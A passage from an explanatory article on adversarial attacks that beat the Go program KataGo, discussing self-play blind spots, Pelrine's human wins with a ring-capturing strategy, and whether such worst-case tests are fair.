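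In practice, the two players in self-play stop exploring lines that both of them misjudge, although an idealised form of self-play converges in theory to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest training with a varied population of opponents, which might uncover the misjudged lines but would take more computation.

### Are worst-case tests fair?

Attacks of this kind give the attacker large advantages. The adversary could play as many games as it needed against an opponent that did not learn from its defeats, and it could look up KataGo's likely replies. No human champion has to play under those conditions. No program comes close to perfect play in Go, so finding a weakness is not surprising in itself. Training the adversary also took substantial compute, though much less than training KataGo.

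Pelrine's wins weaken these points because they show that the attack doesn't depend on a long memorised sequence or on details of KataGo's network. Pelrine learned a general strategy from game records and used it against a bot without being able to inspect its network. Playing against a program with fixed weights is also realistic, because most people use KataGo that way.

The objection has more force against the later attacks, which need more computation for each percentage point of wins and often fail when KataGo searches deeply. The game collection *Adversarial policies in Go* includes Pelrine's win by hand over the December 2023 network, but KataGo used only one visit per move in that game. When KataGo searches more, the attacker must play more precisely, which people find difficult to learn.

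Whether the attacks are a fair test also depends on the claim being tested. They fairly test the broader claim that KataGo has learned to tell which groups are safe. People can easily teach a novice to defend a ring, but KataGo still lost rings after training on many examples. Shin's match is better evidence of KataGo's ordinary play, which can reasonably matter more to someone who wants a strong practice partner or an analysis of a normal game.
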